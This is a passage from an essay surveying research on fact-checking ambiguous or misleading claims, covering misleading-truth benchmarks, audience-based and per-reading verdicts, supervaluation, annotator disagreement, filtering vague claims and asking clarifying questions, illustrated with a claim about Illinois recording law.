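A model that draws the wrong conclusion from a true statement is unlikely to warn anyone else that the statement is misleading. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English. One question was which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the accompanying hint was that he married a German student in 1931, which is true but omits that this was his second marriage.

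With no hint, the models chose the right answer about 48% of the time. A true but misleading hint cut that to 25% in Farsi and 23% in English, and the models chose the answer it pointed to about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o seemed the most resistant, but the same pair of figures appears for it under two conditions, so at least one of them may be a copying error.

Confidence in the hints does not explain why the models followed them. When Shafiei and colleagues presented the hints alone, the models labelled only about half of them true. They were more likely to change an answer after a hint they had labelled uncertain or false than after one they had labelled true. Perhaps they knew less about the subjects of the hints they had not labelled true, and so had less reason to keep their original answers.

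The test was demanding because the models received only the hint and had to choose one of four answers, with no option to say that the information was insufficient. The models are also old by late 2026 standards.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adds an "insufficient information" option and compares misleading truths directly with falsehoods. Some of its 959 questions ask for a state's minimum wage on a particular date. The out-of-scope context gives the true wage for a different date or state, and the false context assigns that same figure to the date and state in the question, so both point to the same wrong answer.

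The table shows how often six models switched to the wrong answer on questions that each had first answered correctly without any context.

| Context supplied | True but out of scope | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading context alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading context with the correct fact | 0.9% | 21.0% |

One model, OLMo 2, accounts for part of the first figure. Out-of-scope facts misled it in 73% of cases, compared with 16% to 26% for the other five.

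In a separate test on 200 questions, the models identified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope facts as not applying to the question, although each fact stated its own date, place or subject. They made fewer errors when they correctly judged that a fact didn't apply, but still gave the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable context, and otherwise abstain, roughly halved the errors caused by out-of-scope facts. But they then abstained on 78% of the questions and answered only 7% correctly, down from 57%.

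All six were fairly small open models, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the three that had it, so larger models may do better. But real documents often don't state their scope. A 2012 web page on Illinois recording law may just describe "the law", which makes the mismatch harder to notice than in Wang and colleagues' test. Their results suggest that also finding a current page would remove most of the danger.

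Neither team tested whether models can predict what people will believe, which this policy requires. Neither team gave people the same misleading material to see whether they made the same mistakes as the models, so the results don't show whether a model's own mistakes predict its readers' mistakes.

### Whose beliefs count

Audiences differ in how they read the same sentence. A biologist who tells colleagues that evolution is a theory misleads nobody, but some members of the public will think that "theory" means a guess. A verdict on a sentence therefore applies only to a particular audience, and it can change when somebody shares the sentence more widely. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If a post misleads 60% of the teenagers who see it and nobody else, and teenagers are 10% of its audience, only 6% of the audience is misled. The FTC judges an advertisement by its effect on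 the group it targets, but that approach would catch this problem only if the post was aimed at teenagers.

An AI assistant can judge what its audience will believe more easily than a newspaper can, because it usually has one reader at a time. If a tenant asks whether they can record their next call, the assistant can tell which misunderstanding would matter. The objection that readers' beliefs are hard to predict has more force against a single label on a public post.

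What people conclude from a claim is also hard to measure. The FTC accepts surveys, expert opinion and tests of advertisements on consumers, although it often judges the meaning from the advertisement alone. But it doesn't always rely on its own impression. In 1976 it dismissed a complaint that a company selling unmarked crafts in Alaska had led buyers to think Alaska Natives had made them by hand, because nobody had produced evidence that buyers assumed this.

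A checker handling thousands of claims can't survey readers about each one. Small surveys are also imprecise. If 20% of 100 respondents misunderstand a claim, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, enough to change the verdict at many thresholds. A language model could estimate the share of readers who misunderstand, but then the verdict depends on an unchecked estimate. The most practical compromise is probably to survey readers about common types of claim, such as generics and "up to" offers, and use the results to correct the model's estimates.

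The most serious objection to this policy is that speakers get blamed for conclusions they never intended. A checker can avoid some of this blame by describing the claim's effect rather than the speaker's motives, and many fact-checkers have a label for this, such as "misleading". But the label still harms the speaker's reputation. Opponents could also exploit the policy by spreading a hostile misreading of a speaker's sentence until enough people believed it for the claim to fail the check.

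The Danish pastry rule offers some protection because it excludes misreadings that are both unreasonable and rare. The materiality test also helps, since every statement leaves something out and only some omissions affect what people do. But both limits require judgement. A checker that decides which misunderstandings are reasonable is doing more than measuring what the audience believes, and two checkers with the same survey results could reach different verdicts.

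### The audience verdict on the Illinois claim

With a threshold of 20%, and the plausibilities assumed earlier, the claim "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation" gets these verdicts today, leaving the exemptions aside:

| What comes before the claim | r1 / r2 / r3 | Misled share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40% | refuted |
| "My landlord secretly taped our phone call." | 90 / 7 / 3 | 10% | supported |
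| "I put my phone on the table and pressed record, and my landlord told me to stop." | 15 / 75 / 10 | 85% | refuted |
| "Everyone at the meeting agreed to be recorded, but my manager wouldn't allow it." | 3 / 7 / 90 | 97% | refuted |

The policy differs from checking the intended meaning only when the claim stands alone. A checker of intended meaning would then confirm the claim because most readers take it as r1, while this checker would refute it because four in ten don't. The true figure could be higher because the claim has no quantifier, and if people treat it like a generic, more of them may assume it covers nearly all recordings. However, the experiments dealt with animals and people, not laws.

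In 2010, r2 was also true, so the claim would have misled only the 10% who read it as r3, and the verdict on the claim alone would have been "supported". In mid-2014, Illinois had no eavesdropping statute, so the claim would have failed on every reading.

The two false readings are not equally harmful. Someone who believes r2 may miss a chance to record a meeting openly, but someone who sees "refuted" and concludes that secret recording is allowed may commit a crime. If a fifth of tenants would draw that conclusion, the one-word verdict fails the same test as the claim, so the checker needs to add that secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent is generally illegal.

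## Giving a verdict for each reading

A checker doesn't have to choose between the readings of a claim. It can list the plausible ones, check each, and report which are true. For the claim that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation, leaving the exemptions aside, the result today would be:

- Supported, if it means secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent (r1).
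- Refuted, if it means recording any conversation without everyone's consent (r2).
- Refuted, if it means recording any conversation, even with everyone's consent (r3).

The main argument for this policy is that the checker doesn't silently choose one reading. It doesn't have to guess who is asking, because a tenant whose landlord secretly recorded a call can use the first line and a tenant who openly put a phone on the table to record can use the second. Anyone who disagrees with the result can also see whether they disagree about the law or about what the sentence means.

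A list that gives each reading's verdict and plausibility contains most of what the other policies need. A checker that goes by intended meaning would report the verdict on the most plausible reading, a charitable checker would look for a true reading above its plausibility threshold, and a checker concerned with the audience would add up the plausibilities of the false readings. Nobody could reconstruct the list from a single verdict such as "refuted".

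The idea of answering every reading began with questions rather than claims. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. For each answer, they also changed the question just enough to make that answer the only correct one. For example, someone asked when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer is 4 November 2001 for its London premiere and 16 November for its release in cinemas. In the part of the data that other annotators checked, over half of the questions had more than one answer. The annotators often noticed this only after reading several pages.

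### Averaging the readings

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose combining the readings into a single number. They are concerned with statements that AI systems make, but the method would work for any claim. One of their examples is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true of height and false of volume. Evaluators give each reading an accuracy score a, from 0 to 1, and weight it by its plausibility:

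score = p1 × a1 + p2 × a2 + … + pn × an

If 90% of listeners think of height, the Everest claim scores 0.9. A statement fails if its score is below a set threshold and a benchmark group of AI systems would also have scored it that low.

They base plausibility on the listener because the aim is to avoid deceiving listeners. They suggest that one way to measure it is to ask listeners how likely the speaker, if asked to clarify, would be to choose a given reading. The answers can show that a listener is torn between two readings, whereas a head count would record that person under only one.

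This sum gave the Illinois claim 0.6 earlier, with plausibilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and every accuracy score either 1 or 0. Accuracy scores can also fall between 0 and 1. The exemptions make r1 slightly inaccurate, so it might get 0.9. r2 is right about secret recordings of private conversations, so it might get 0.3. The total is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.63.

A rumour with only one meaning could also score 0.63, if the evidence made it 63% likely to be true. More evidence would help with the rumour but not with the Illinois claim, because the law is already known and only the claim's meaning is uncertain. The opposite claim, "It is legal in Illinois to record a conversation", could score 0.63 as well, if 63% of readers thought it meant recording openly or with consent. A tenant who saw both scores would still not know which recordings are legal, but could find out from a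 list of verdicts for each reading of either claim.

Evans and colleagues notice a similar problem when averaging over many statements, since a large number of half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. They suggest measuring each statement's falsity as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a is now an exponent the evaluators choose. When a is 1, ten statements with an accuracy of 0.9 count as much as one complete falsehood. When a is 3, the falsehood counts a hundred times as much as the ten combined. A higher exponent makes serious errors harder to hide, but the result is still one number.

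They take a different approach to sentences that make several claims. Evaluators would check the two parts of "It will rain in New York, and it will not rain in San Francisco" separately, looking for a falsehood in either. Treating an ambiguous claim the same way would mean listing its readings and checking each one. They also recommend keeping interpretation separate from evaluation, so that different evaluators judge the same propositions. A published list of readings would make that easy.

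### Requiring truth on every reading

Supervaluation, a theory that the philosopher Kit Fine applied to vague language in 1975, combines readings by unanimity instead of averaging. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. An admissible reading is any way of making the sentence precise that fits what its words mean. Here are the two methods applied to the Illinois claim, with simple scores of 1 for a true reading and 0 for a false one:

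| Law of | r1 | r2 | r3 | Weighted score | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | true | true | false | 0.9 | neither |
| Mid-2014 | false | false | false | 0 | false |
| Today | true | false | false | 0.6 | neither |

Supervaluation ignores how many people hold each reading, so its verdict depends heavily on which readings are admissible. If the checker excluded r3 in 2010 as too odd, the verdict would change from "neither" to "true", while the weighted score would rise only from 0.9 to 1.

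A supervaluationist and a charitable checker who consider the same readings call the same claims false, since both require every reading to be false. The supervaluationist calls a claim true only if every reading is true, whereas the charitable checker needs only one true reading. A user can therefore rely on "true" from a supervaluationist whichever reading they had in mind. But the supervaluationist answers "neither" for any claim that is true on one reading and false on another, so the user learns only that the readings conflict.

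The theory's main advantage is that it preserves ordinary logic. "Either it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation or it isn't" is true on every reading, and therefore true, although each half alone is neither true nor false. A system that split this sentence and checked the halves separately could not confirm either one. To get the right result, it would have to check the whole sentence under one reading at a time.

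### Learning from disagreement between annotators

The Illinois claim comes from AmbiFC, a dataset that provides some of the best evidence on how often people read the same claim and evidence differently. Glockner and colleagues started with yes-or-no questions from Google searches, which crowdworkers turned into statements with as few changes as possible. Each question came with a Wikipedia page that answered it. The researchers divided the page into passages of up to 20 sentences, and annotators marked whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. They then judged the claim against the whole passage. Two people judged each passage, and three more did so if either of the first two had found evidence. The dataset contains 10,722 claims and 51,369 claim-passage pairs.

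*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the dataset, which used software to reduce each set of judgements to one label. The 2024 version keeps all the judgements.

Annotators could also flag a verdict as uncertain, or flag a neutral passage as relevant. Among pairs with at least five judgements, some annotators chose "supported" and others "refuted" for 21.6% of the flagged pairs and 11.3% of the rest, or about a fifth overall. Agreement (1 is perfect) was 0.206 for the flagged pairs and 0.553 for the others. So annotators often seem to realise that someone else might judge differently.

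To find out why annotators disagreed, Glockner and colleagues examined 384 pairs for wording that required readers to infer something. Agreement fell most when a claim was vague or underspecified, or when the evidence only made it probable. The length of the claim and the evidence made no significant difference. Together, the factors explained 37% of the variation, and the rest could come from carelessness or other causes. However, annotators who disagreed about a claim had often relied on different sentences. In a particularly contested part of the data, agreement about which sentences were evidence was 0.565 among annotators who reached the same verdict, compared with 0.264 among annotators in general.

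The researchers then trained models on these judgements in several ways. They measured how close a model's predicted shares of "supported", "refuted" and "neutral" came to the annotators' shares:

closeness = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between predicted and actual shares)

If 40% of annotators choose "refuted" and 60% "neutral", a model that predicts 100% "neutral" scores 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. Another test measured whether the models could name every verdict that at least 20% of annotators had chosen, using F1, which penalises both missing and extra verdicts.

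| What the model learned from | Closeness | F1 for naming every common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 0.760 | 0.777 |
| One label, with the model's confidence adjusted afterwards | 0.795 | 0.812 |
| Several labels per pair, without their shares | 0.782 | 0.881 |
| The full spread of labels | 0.826 | 0.862 |

Training on the full spread clearly helped, but about half of its gain in closeness over the single label came from adjusting confidence alone. In a second comparison, adding the pairs flagged as ambiguous to the training data raised closeness on flagged pairs from 0.642 to 0.751 and lowered it on the others only from 0.928 to 0.905.

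A spread of verdicts is still much less useful than a list of readings, because it doesn't show which reading leads to which verdict. It can also miss a reading. Annotators of the Illinois claim split between "refuted" and "neutral", so even a perfect prediction of their judgements would not show that the claim is true of secret recording. The models were also only weakly sensitive to the reasons for a verdict. Showing a model only the sentences that one side had relied on, instead of only the other side's, raised the probability of the matching verdict by an average of just 12 percentage points.

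### Training a model to write the list

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to state up to five readings of a question and answer each. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training favours those that earn the highest reward. The rewards were:

- For an ambiguous question, recall: the number of valid answers the model found, divided by the number that exist.
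- For a clear question, precision: the number of correct answers the model gave, divided by the number it gave in total.

If an ambiguous question has three valid answers and the model gives two of them plus a wrong one, it earns 2/3, with no penalty for the wrong answer. If it gives four different answers to a clear question and one is right, it earns 1/4. When answers are in ordinary language, a partial match earns partial credit. Training requires only the valid answers, so nobody has to write out the readings.

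The researchers tested the method on questions about a passage and on requests to search a database. One request was to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", and the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The table shows how often each model found every valid answer to an ambiguous question.

| Model | Passages | Databases |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, instructed to list readings | 45.5% | 3.8% |
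| Better of two models about 60 times larger, with the same instructions | 50.4% | 18.3% |
| Small model, trained to copy correct answers | 20.3% | 58.8% |
| Small model, trained with the two rewards | 61.0% | 74.1% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 16.0% on the database requests at its highest reasoning setting. The trained model also found every answer for 49.1% of requests in a second database collection it had not trained on. Human judges found that about nine in ten of its stated readings fitted the answers beside them. Pooling the answers from ten runs of the untrained model produced every valid answer to only 18.7% of the passage questions and to none of the database requests, because the model kept choosing the same reading.

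Using this method for fact-checking would require training data that contains the readings as well as the verdicts. Answers to questions vary, but a checker has only a few verdicts to choose from. If the reward counted only verdicts, a model could earn full marks on every claim with conflicting readings by returning both "supported" and "refuted", without finding the readings.

### Ambiguity that isn't there

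A model rewarded for finding readings may invent them. On clear questions about passages, Saparina and Lapata's model nearly always included the right answer, but on average only 40.7% of the answers it gave were correct. For clear database requests, the figure was 74.7%. For the request about horror films, the model listed five readings, four of which meant the same thing. The researchers prefer extra readings to a silent mistake, especially when safety is at stake. In fact-checking, though, an invented reading can give someone who made a plainly false claim a way to defend it.

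People also find ambiguity where there is none. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true on one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this test, because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" also has several valid answers, but it is clear because the Colosseum is in Rome, Italy and Europe all at once. By the same test, 206 of the AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are clear. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found implausible readings in the AmbigQA data. AmbigQA's estimate that over half of questions are ambiguous is therefore probably too high.

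A fact-checker can adapt the test by listing two readings separately only if their verdicts differ. In 2010, r1 and r2 were both true, so one line about recording without everyone's consent would have covered both. Today r2 and r3 are both false, so the checker could say, "True of secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent, but not of every recording." This is hardly longer than an ordinary verdict with an explanation.

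### Unequal readings in an equal list

Lists can create a false balance between likely and far-fetched readings. In the example where a tenant writes that a landlord secretly taped a call and adds that recording is illegal in Illinois, we assumed that 90% of readers would take the claim as r1, which is true. The full list has one "supported" and two "refuted", so a hurried reader might conclude that the claim is mostly false. The opposite can happen with the claim that Ronald Reagan never raised taxes, which almost everyone would understand in a way that makes it false. If the checker adds "supported, if it means that tax rates were lower when he left office", Reagan's defenders can quote that verdict to back the claim.

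Some of the research on listing readings doesn't address this problem. Min and colleagues asked for "equally plausible" answers, and Berant and colleagues assumed in training that every reading of a question was equally likely. A fact-checker could put the most plausible reading first, introduce it with words like "most people would take this to mean", and leave out readings below a plausibility threshold. A threshold does less harm here than in the charitable policy, because a small change in plausibility only adds or removes a reading instead of reversing the verdict.

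### How many readings to include

Min and colleagues acknowledge that it is inherently difficult to know whether one has found every reading. For questions like when the new season of a television series comes out, they told annotators to stop at the three most recent seasons. Saparina and Lapata stop at five readings, although about 7% of the AmbigQA questions have more, and one has 41. They suggest that asking the user may be better for questions with more than five.

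Berant and colleagues offer a less arbitrary rule. They score a conversation by the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 100, and subtract a cost for each word. If listing more readings adds m words and raises expected accuracy by δ points, it is worthwhile when:

cost per word × m < δ

Suppose a reader gets a correct answer only if their reading is on the list, and each line takes ten words. For the Illinois claim, adding r2 to a list with only r1 gains 30 points, and adding r3 gains another 10. With a penalty of 0.7 points per word, each line subtracts 7 points, so r2 and r3 both belong on the list, but a reading that only 1% of people hold does not. With a penalty of 5 points per word, which might suit a voice assistant, each line subtracts 50 points, so the checker should stop after r1.

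Stating such a rule isn't enough to make models follow it. When Berant and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash the penalty per word, it gave answers covering several readings in 67% of conversations at 0.1 points per word and still did so in 58% at 5 points. Training a much smaller model on the rule reduced its share of such answers from 29% to 9%.

The rule also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A rare misreading that could lead someone to commit a crime may deserve a line even if it would otherwise be too implausible to include. A checker could multiply the gain from each line by the harm that line would prevent, but it would then have to estimate the harm too.

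Stopping rules don't help much with vague words, because every possible boundary creates another reading. "He is tall" has one reading for each height at which tallness might begin. Supervaluation can handle this in principle, since a man of 2.1 metres is tall wherever one sensibly draws the line. For a man of 1.83 metres, a checker can report the height and let the user decide. Similarly, if someone asks whether a conversation in a half-empty café was private, the checker can state the Illinois statute's test for a private conversation.

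## Asking, or declining to give a verdict

"Ohio is the best state" could be about schools, taxes, football or almost anything else, so no checker could list all its readings. The last of the six policies is to ask the user what they mean by such a claim, and to decline to give a verdict if nobody can make it more precise.

The policy applies when plausible readings differ in truth and the context doesn't settle which one the speaker meant. Let T be the total plausibility of the true readings, F the total plausibility of the false ones, and c the share of readers for whom the checker wants its verdict to be right, which must be more than half:

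- If T ≥ c, the verdict is "supported".
- If F ≥ c, the verdict is "refuted".
- Otherwise, the checker asks or declines.

This is less strict than Claimify, which extracts nothing from a sentence unless readers would probably agree on its meaning. Here, readers only need to agree closely enough to reach the same verdict. If the evidence leaves most of the readings unsettled, neither total will reach c. Asking what the claim means won't help in that case, so the checker should return "not enough evidence".

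The main argument for the policy is that a verdict on an unclear claim judges something the checker made up. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), for example, describes a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. If a claim was too vague to investigate but the fact-checker's article had looked into a more specific version, annotators were told to use that version. So a complaint that Amazon is hurting communities across the country might become a claim that it is costing them state tax revenue, even though the original post had complained about lost jobs. A verdict about tax revenue could be accurate and still not apply to what the writer said.

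A checker that lists readings at least shows users what it has added. But it can only list readings it has identified. If it asks the user a question instead, the user can supply a reading it missed.

### Filtering out vague claims

Automated systems first apply a version of this policy during claim detection, before they look for evidence. Early systems scored sentences for check-worthiness, meaning how much they deserved a fact-checker's time. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues built the best known, ClaimBuster, to find important factual claims in political speech (*Toward Automated Fact-Checking*). It scored each sentence from 0 to 1. According to *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019), it learned from about 8,000 debate sentences, of which people had marked 1,673 as check-worthy. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) describes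 how the data later grew to 23,533 sentences, drawn from every US presidential general-election debate between 1960 and 2016 and labeled by 101 trained coders over two years.

The coders had three classes to choose from. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* gives an example of each:

- Not factual: "But I think it's time to talk about the future."
- Factual but unimportant: "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant."
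- Check-worthy: "He voted against the first Gulf War."

Coders had no class for a sentence that matters but is too vague to check, so they had to put it in one of these three.

Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, object that check-worthiness depends on who is judging. A climate scientist might see no need to check that climate change is a severe threat, while a sceptic would. They ask instead whether a statement is verifiable, which they define as giving "enough specific information to guide fact-checkers in verification". Their annotation guide illustrates this with three sentences:

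| Sentence | Does it state a verifiable fact? |
|---|---|
| Birmingham is small. | No |
| Birmingham is small compared to London. | Maybe |
| Birmingham is small in population compared to London. | Yes |

Annotators who answered "maybe" then had to decide whether the sentence leaned towards fact or opinion, so the final data has only two classes.

Political speeches contain many sentences like the middle one. Ni and colleagues count a governor's promise that the state's roads "would be the envy of the nation" as verifiable, because someone could compare them with roads elsewhere. But they lean towards "unverifiable" for a governor's claim that a federal vaccination plan was an "outrageous breach of our federal law", because the governor named no law and people interpret the laws differently. Both decisions could easily have gone the other way, and a lawyer would probably find the claim about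 the law easier to investigate than the promise about roads. Two experts labelled 816 sentences from speeches, and their agreement before discussing them was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Most of their disagreements were about whether a partly vague sentence was verifiable.

AFaCTA is also the name of the researchers' labelling method, in which a language model judges each sentence in three ways. It answers directly, it extracts the factual part and reasons about it, and it argues both sides before another call picks the better argument. Each result counts as one vote. GPT-4 was more accurate than the experts on about half the sentences, those where all the votes agreed. It was less accurate on the rest, so the researchers recommend sending those to a person.

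A verifiable claim can still be ambiguous. Ni and colleagues count "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable because a checker could consult rankings or surveys. But those sources could disagree, and the checker would still have to decide what "best" means.

Newer methods have not removed this difficulty. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) uses Wikipedia to look up the people, places and organisations that a sentence mentions, then gives a classifier a summary. This can reveal, for example, that Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters, so a claim that they would have made a vaccine by now isn't checkable. But a reader can't learn what "small" means from background about Birmingham. On AFaCTA's political sentences, the best version was 86.45% accurate, effectively tied with the earlier method at 86.27%. Three people who read summaries for 40 tweets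 rated them 2.9 out of 3 for relevance but only about 1.6 for usefulness in deciding whether the tweet was verifiable.

Check-worthiness is also still used. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) describes a method for a commercial fact-checking service, with a prompt that ranks "loosely phrased generalizations" near the bottom. But ClaimBuster's coders marked some very loose sentences as check-worthy, including "But the Middle East still controls a lot of the prices." This mismatch may partly explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, reached F1 scores of only 0.685 and 0.631 for the check-worthy class in the 2016 debates.

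Amatya and colleagues correct a model's score by comparing it with people's labels (1 for check-worthy, 0 for not) on the most similar sentences:

corrected score = model's score + average of (label − model's score) over those sentences

The correction raised a small model's overall F1 from 0.568 to 0.760, but it carries over the coders' inconsistency about vague sentences. It raised the score for "Iran now and Russia are now against us" from 0.10 to 0.52, just enough to count as check-worthy, and lowered the score for the sentence about the Middle East from 0.70 to −0.03, although the coders had marked both as check-worthy.

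### What filtering loses

There are good reasons to filter out uncheckable claims. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that fact-checking takes a lot of time, and that it can take effort even to find out whether a claim is checkable. Working on "Ohio is the best state" leaves less time for checking a false claim about a medicine.

But vague claims can mislead people too. "Crime is out of control" can frighten voters in a town where crime is falling, perhaps more than a number would, because each listener can imagine their own. Suppose a speech contains six precise, true claims and four vague, misleading ones. If a filter removes the vague claims, the speech scores 6/6. Politicians who know this have a reason to say that crime is out of control rather than that it has doubled, since only the second claim could be marked "refuted".

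A vague claim can still get through extraction if it is attributed to someone. The extraction prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* excludes generic opinions but treats a report of what somebody said as a verifiable fact, even if it was speculation. "The governor says crime is out of control" would therefore pass, and a checker could mark it "supported" because the governor did say it. Someone skimming the results might think the checker had confirmed something about crime.

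Researchers also filter their test data. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) started with fact-checkers' published claims and removed questions, unattributed quotes, claims with unresolved pronouns and other unclear forms, leaving 20,871 claims. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a long-running research competition whose verification task that year concerns claims about numbers and times. These choices are sensible for measuring accuracy, but a model can score well on such data without having to recognise that a claim is too unclear to judge.

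A system that silently filters out claims follows only half of the policy. It withholds the verdict but doesn't tell the user that it skipped a claim or what would make the claim checkable.

### AVeriTeC's "Claim Too Vague"

AVeriTeC is unusual in having a label for the problem, but annotators could use it only at the very end of the process:

1. One annotator extracted the claim from a fact-checking article and added any missing context.
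2. A second wrote questions about it, found answers online and gave a verdict.
3. A third gave a verdict from those questions and answers alone, without seeing the article.
4. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the second and third steps. The last of them could choose "Claim Too Vague".

The instructions reserved the label for claims that an annotator could understand but not interpret with enough certainty. The example given was "Ohio is the best state."

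Schlichtkrull and colleagues' statistics cover the 4,568 claims in the finished dataset, each labelled "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". Claims labelled "Claim Too Vague" were evidently left out, so the statistics don't show how often annotators chose that label. Between 24% and 28% of the included claims had gone through the second round, so initial disagreement was common, but much of it came from missing evidence or simple mistakes.

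Even a full count would understate the number of vague claims, because the first annotator had already replaced some with the fact-checker's more specific version. The label also depended on annotators disagreeing, so a vague claim got an ordinary verdict if two annotators silently chose the same reading.

Other datasets use a label that mixes unclear claims with unanswered ones. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), annotators marked a claim "unverifiable" if they found no evidence within three minutes. The label could mean nobody had studied the question, or the annotator didn't know what to search for. A user needs to know which, because rewording the claim helps only in the second case.

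### Medical claims that experts could not pin down

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, tried to find out how well fact-checking works under nearly ideal conditions. They gave five clinical experts health claims from Reddit, each with the original post and summaries of ten randomised trials. To narrow the possible interpretations, they added descriptors of the patients, the intervention and the outcome that each claim was about. The experts also met during each round to discuss disagreements. In the final round, all five judged the same five claims:

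| What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether a trial's patients matched the claim | 0.416 |
| Whether its intervention matched | 0.714 |
| Whether its outcome matched | 0.200 |
| Whether the trial was relevant overall | 0.155 |
| Whether the trial supported the claim | 0.170 |
| Verdict based on the trials | 0.124 |
| Verdict based on their own expertise | −0.184 |

The researchers had hoped for about 0.5. Only the intervention reached that, perhaps because an intervention usually has a name, such as "pineapple juice". The outcome descriptors sometimes just repeated the vague part of the claim. For example, one person with ADHD wrote that herbs "are proven to be helping with regulating the cycle", and the descriptor gave the outcome as regulating the menstrual cycle. Some experts took that to mean easing symptoms, and others skipping periods.

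These figures come from only five claims, so they need some caution. Of the 25 verdicts based on the trials, 20 were "no relevant abstracts", and the experts were unanimous on three claims. When nearly all the verdicts are the same, chance would produce a lot of agreement, so the agreement measure can be low even if people rarely differ. The 20 verdicts also suggest that the biggest obstacle was a lack of suitable trials, which no clarifying question could fix. The evidence that unclear wording caused disagreement comes mainly from the researchers' discussions with the experts.

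The experts in those discussions also disagreed about how serious an error was, even when they read the claim the same way. If pineapple juice helps the sinuses slowly, a claim that it works within days is false, but one expert might call that a minor inaccuracy and another a dangerous one. The experts often accepted each other's written explanations despite having chosen different labels.

### Fact-checking as a conversation

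Joseph and colleagues conclude that a medical fact-checker should behave more like a doctor talking to a patient. For example, the person with ADHD found that their medication seemed to stop working for the last ten days of each cycle. Their doctor had suggested contraceptive pills, and they wondered whether herbs could help instead. The experts thought they were wrong to believe that the cycle affected the medication. A checker that settled on one meaning of "regulating" and replied "supported" would have neither corrected that belief nor helped with the medication. Rewriting the claim to stand alone would make this worse by removing the part of the post that explained why the person was asking.

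The proposed system asks what the person means and looks for mistaken assumptions. It searches for evidence during the conversation, so it can suggest a related question that trials do address if none addresses the claim. If there isn't one, it abstains and says so. It also explains how experts' opinions differ instead of forcing them into one label.

The argument is convincing for someone asking about their own health, because only they know what they want to achieve. It is less convincing for a rumour about somebody else, where the user has no special knowledge of what it means. Joseph and colleagues propose the conversation but don't test whether it leads to better answers, and they acknowledge that it could be slow and hard to scale.

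### When nobody can answer the question

Most people who see a claim online can't reach its writer, and a checker that works through thousands of posts can't wait for replies. Even a writer who replies may pick the reading that is easiest to defend, as the toothpaste advertiser would.

Even when the system can ask the user, the user may not know what the speaker meant. A tenant who pastes in a landlord's message can't say whether the landlord was thinking of secret recordings or all recordings. The system should instead ask what the tenant wants to do. It would then be answering the tenant's own question rather than judging the landlord's claim, but that answer is usually what the tenant needs. The system should also ask about facts the user knows, such as whether everyone knew about the recording, rather than whether it was "surreptitious", which requires a legal judgement.

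Joseph and colleagues suggest that a system with nobody to ask use a method from research on ambiguous questions. The system writes the clarifying questions itself, follows every possible answer, and includes all the results. This means reporting every reading, so it has the same trouble with claims that have hundreds of readings.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a clarifying question takes time, and people often guess instead. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied pairs of players building structures in Minecraft, where one gives instructions and the other follows them. When an instruction referred ambiguously to "the previous one", the builder guessed wrong, was corrected and tried again. Guessing is reasonable when a mistake means a few misplaced blocks and a partner is watching, but someone who acts on a mistaken verdict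 about the law may have no one to correct them.

A question is therefore worth asking if:

chance that the checker's best guess is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Suppose a user needs 10 seconds to answer a clarifying question. If the checker has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong reading and a mistake would waste an hour, guessing loses an average of 24 minutes, so the checker should ask. If the chance is 10% and the user could correct the mistake in a minute, guessing loses an average of only 6 seconds, so the checker shouldn't ask. The checker should also compare asking with listing a verdict for each reading, since a user can read two or three short verdicts in 10 seconds without replying.

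*Stop or Clarify?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, although "clarify" there means gathering more evidence. The system uses records of earlier searches to estimate how much another search would help, and continues only if the benefit seems large enough. It was more accurate on average than the methods they compared it with, though the gain on the smallest of three datasets was inconclusive. A checker that questions users would need similar records of which questions had changed its verdicts.

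### What a refusal leaves standing

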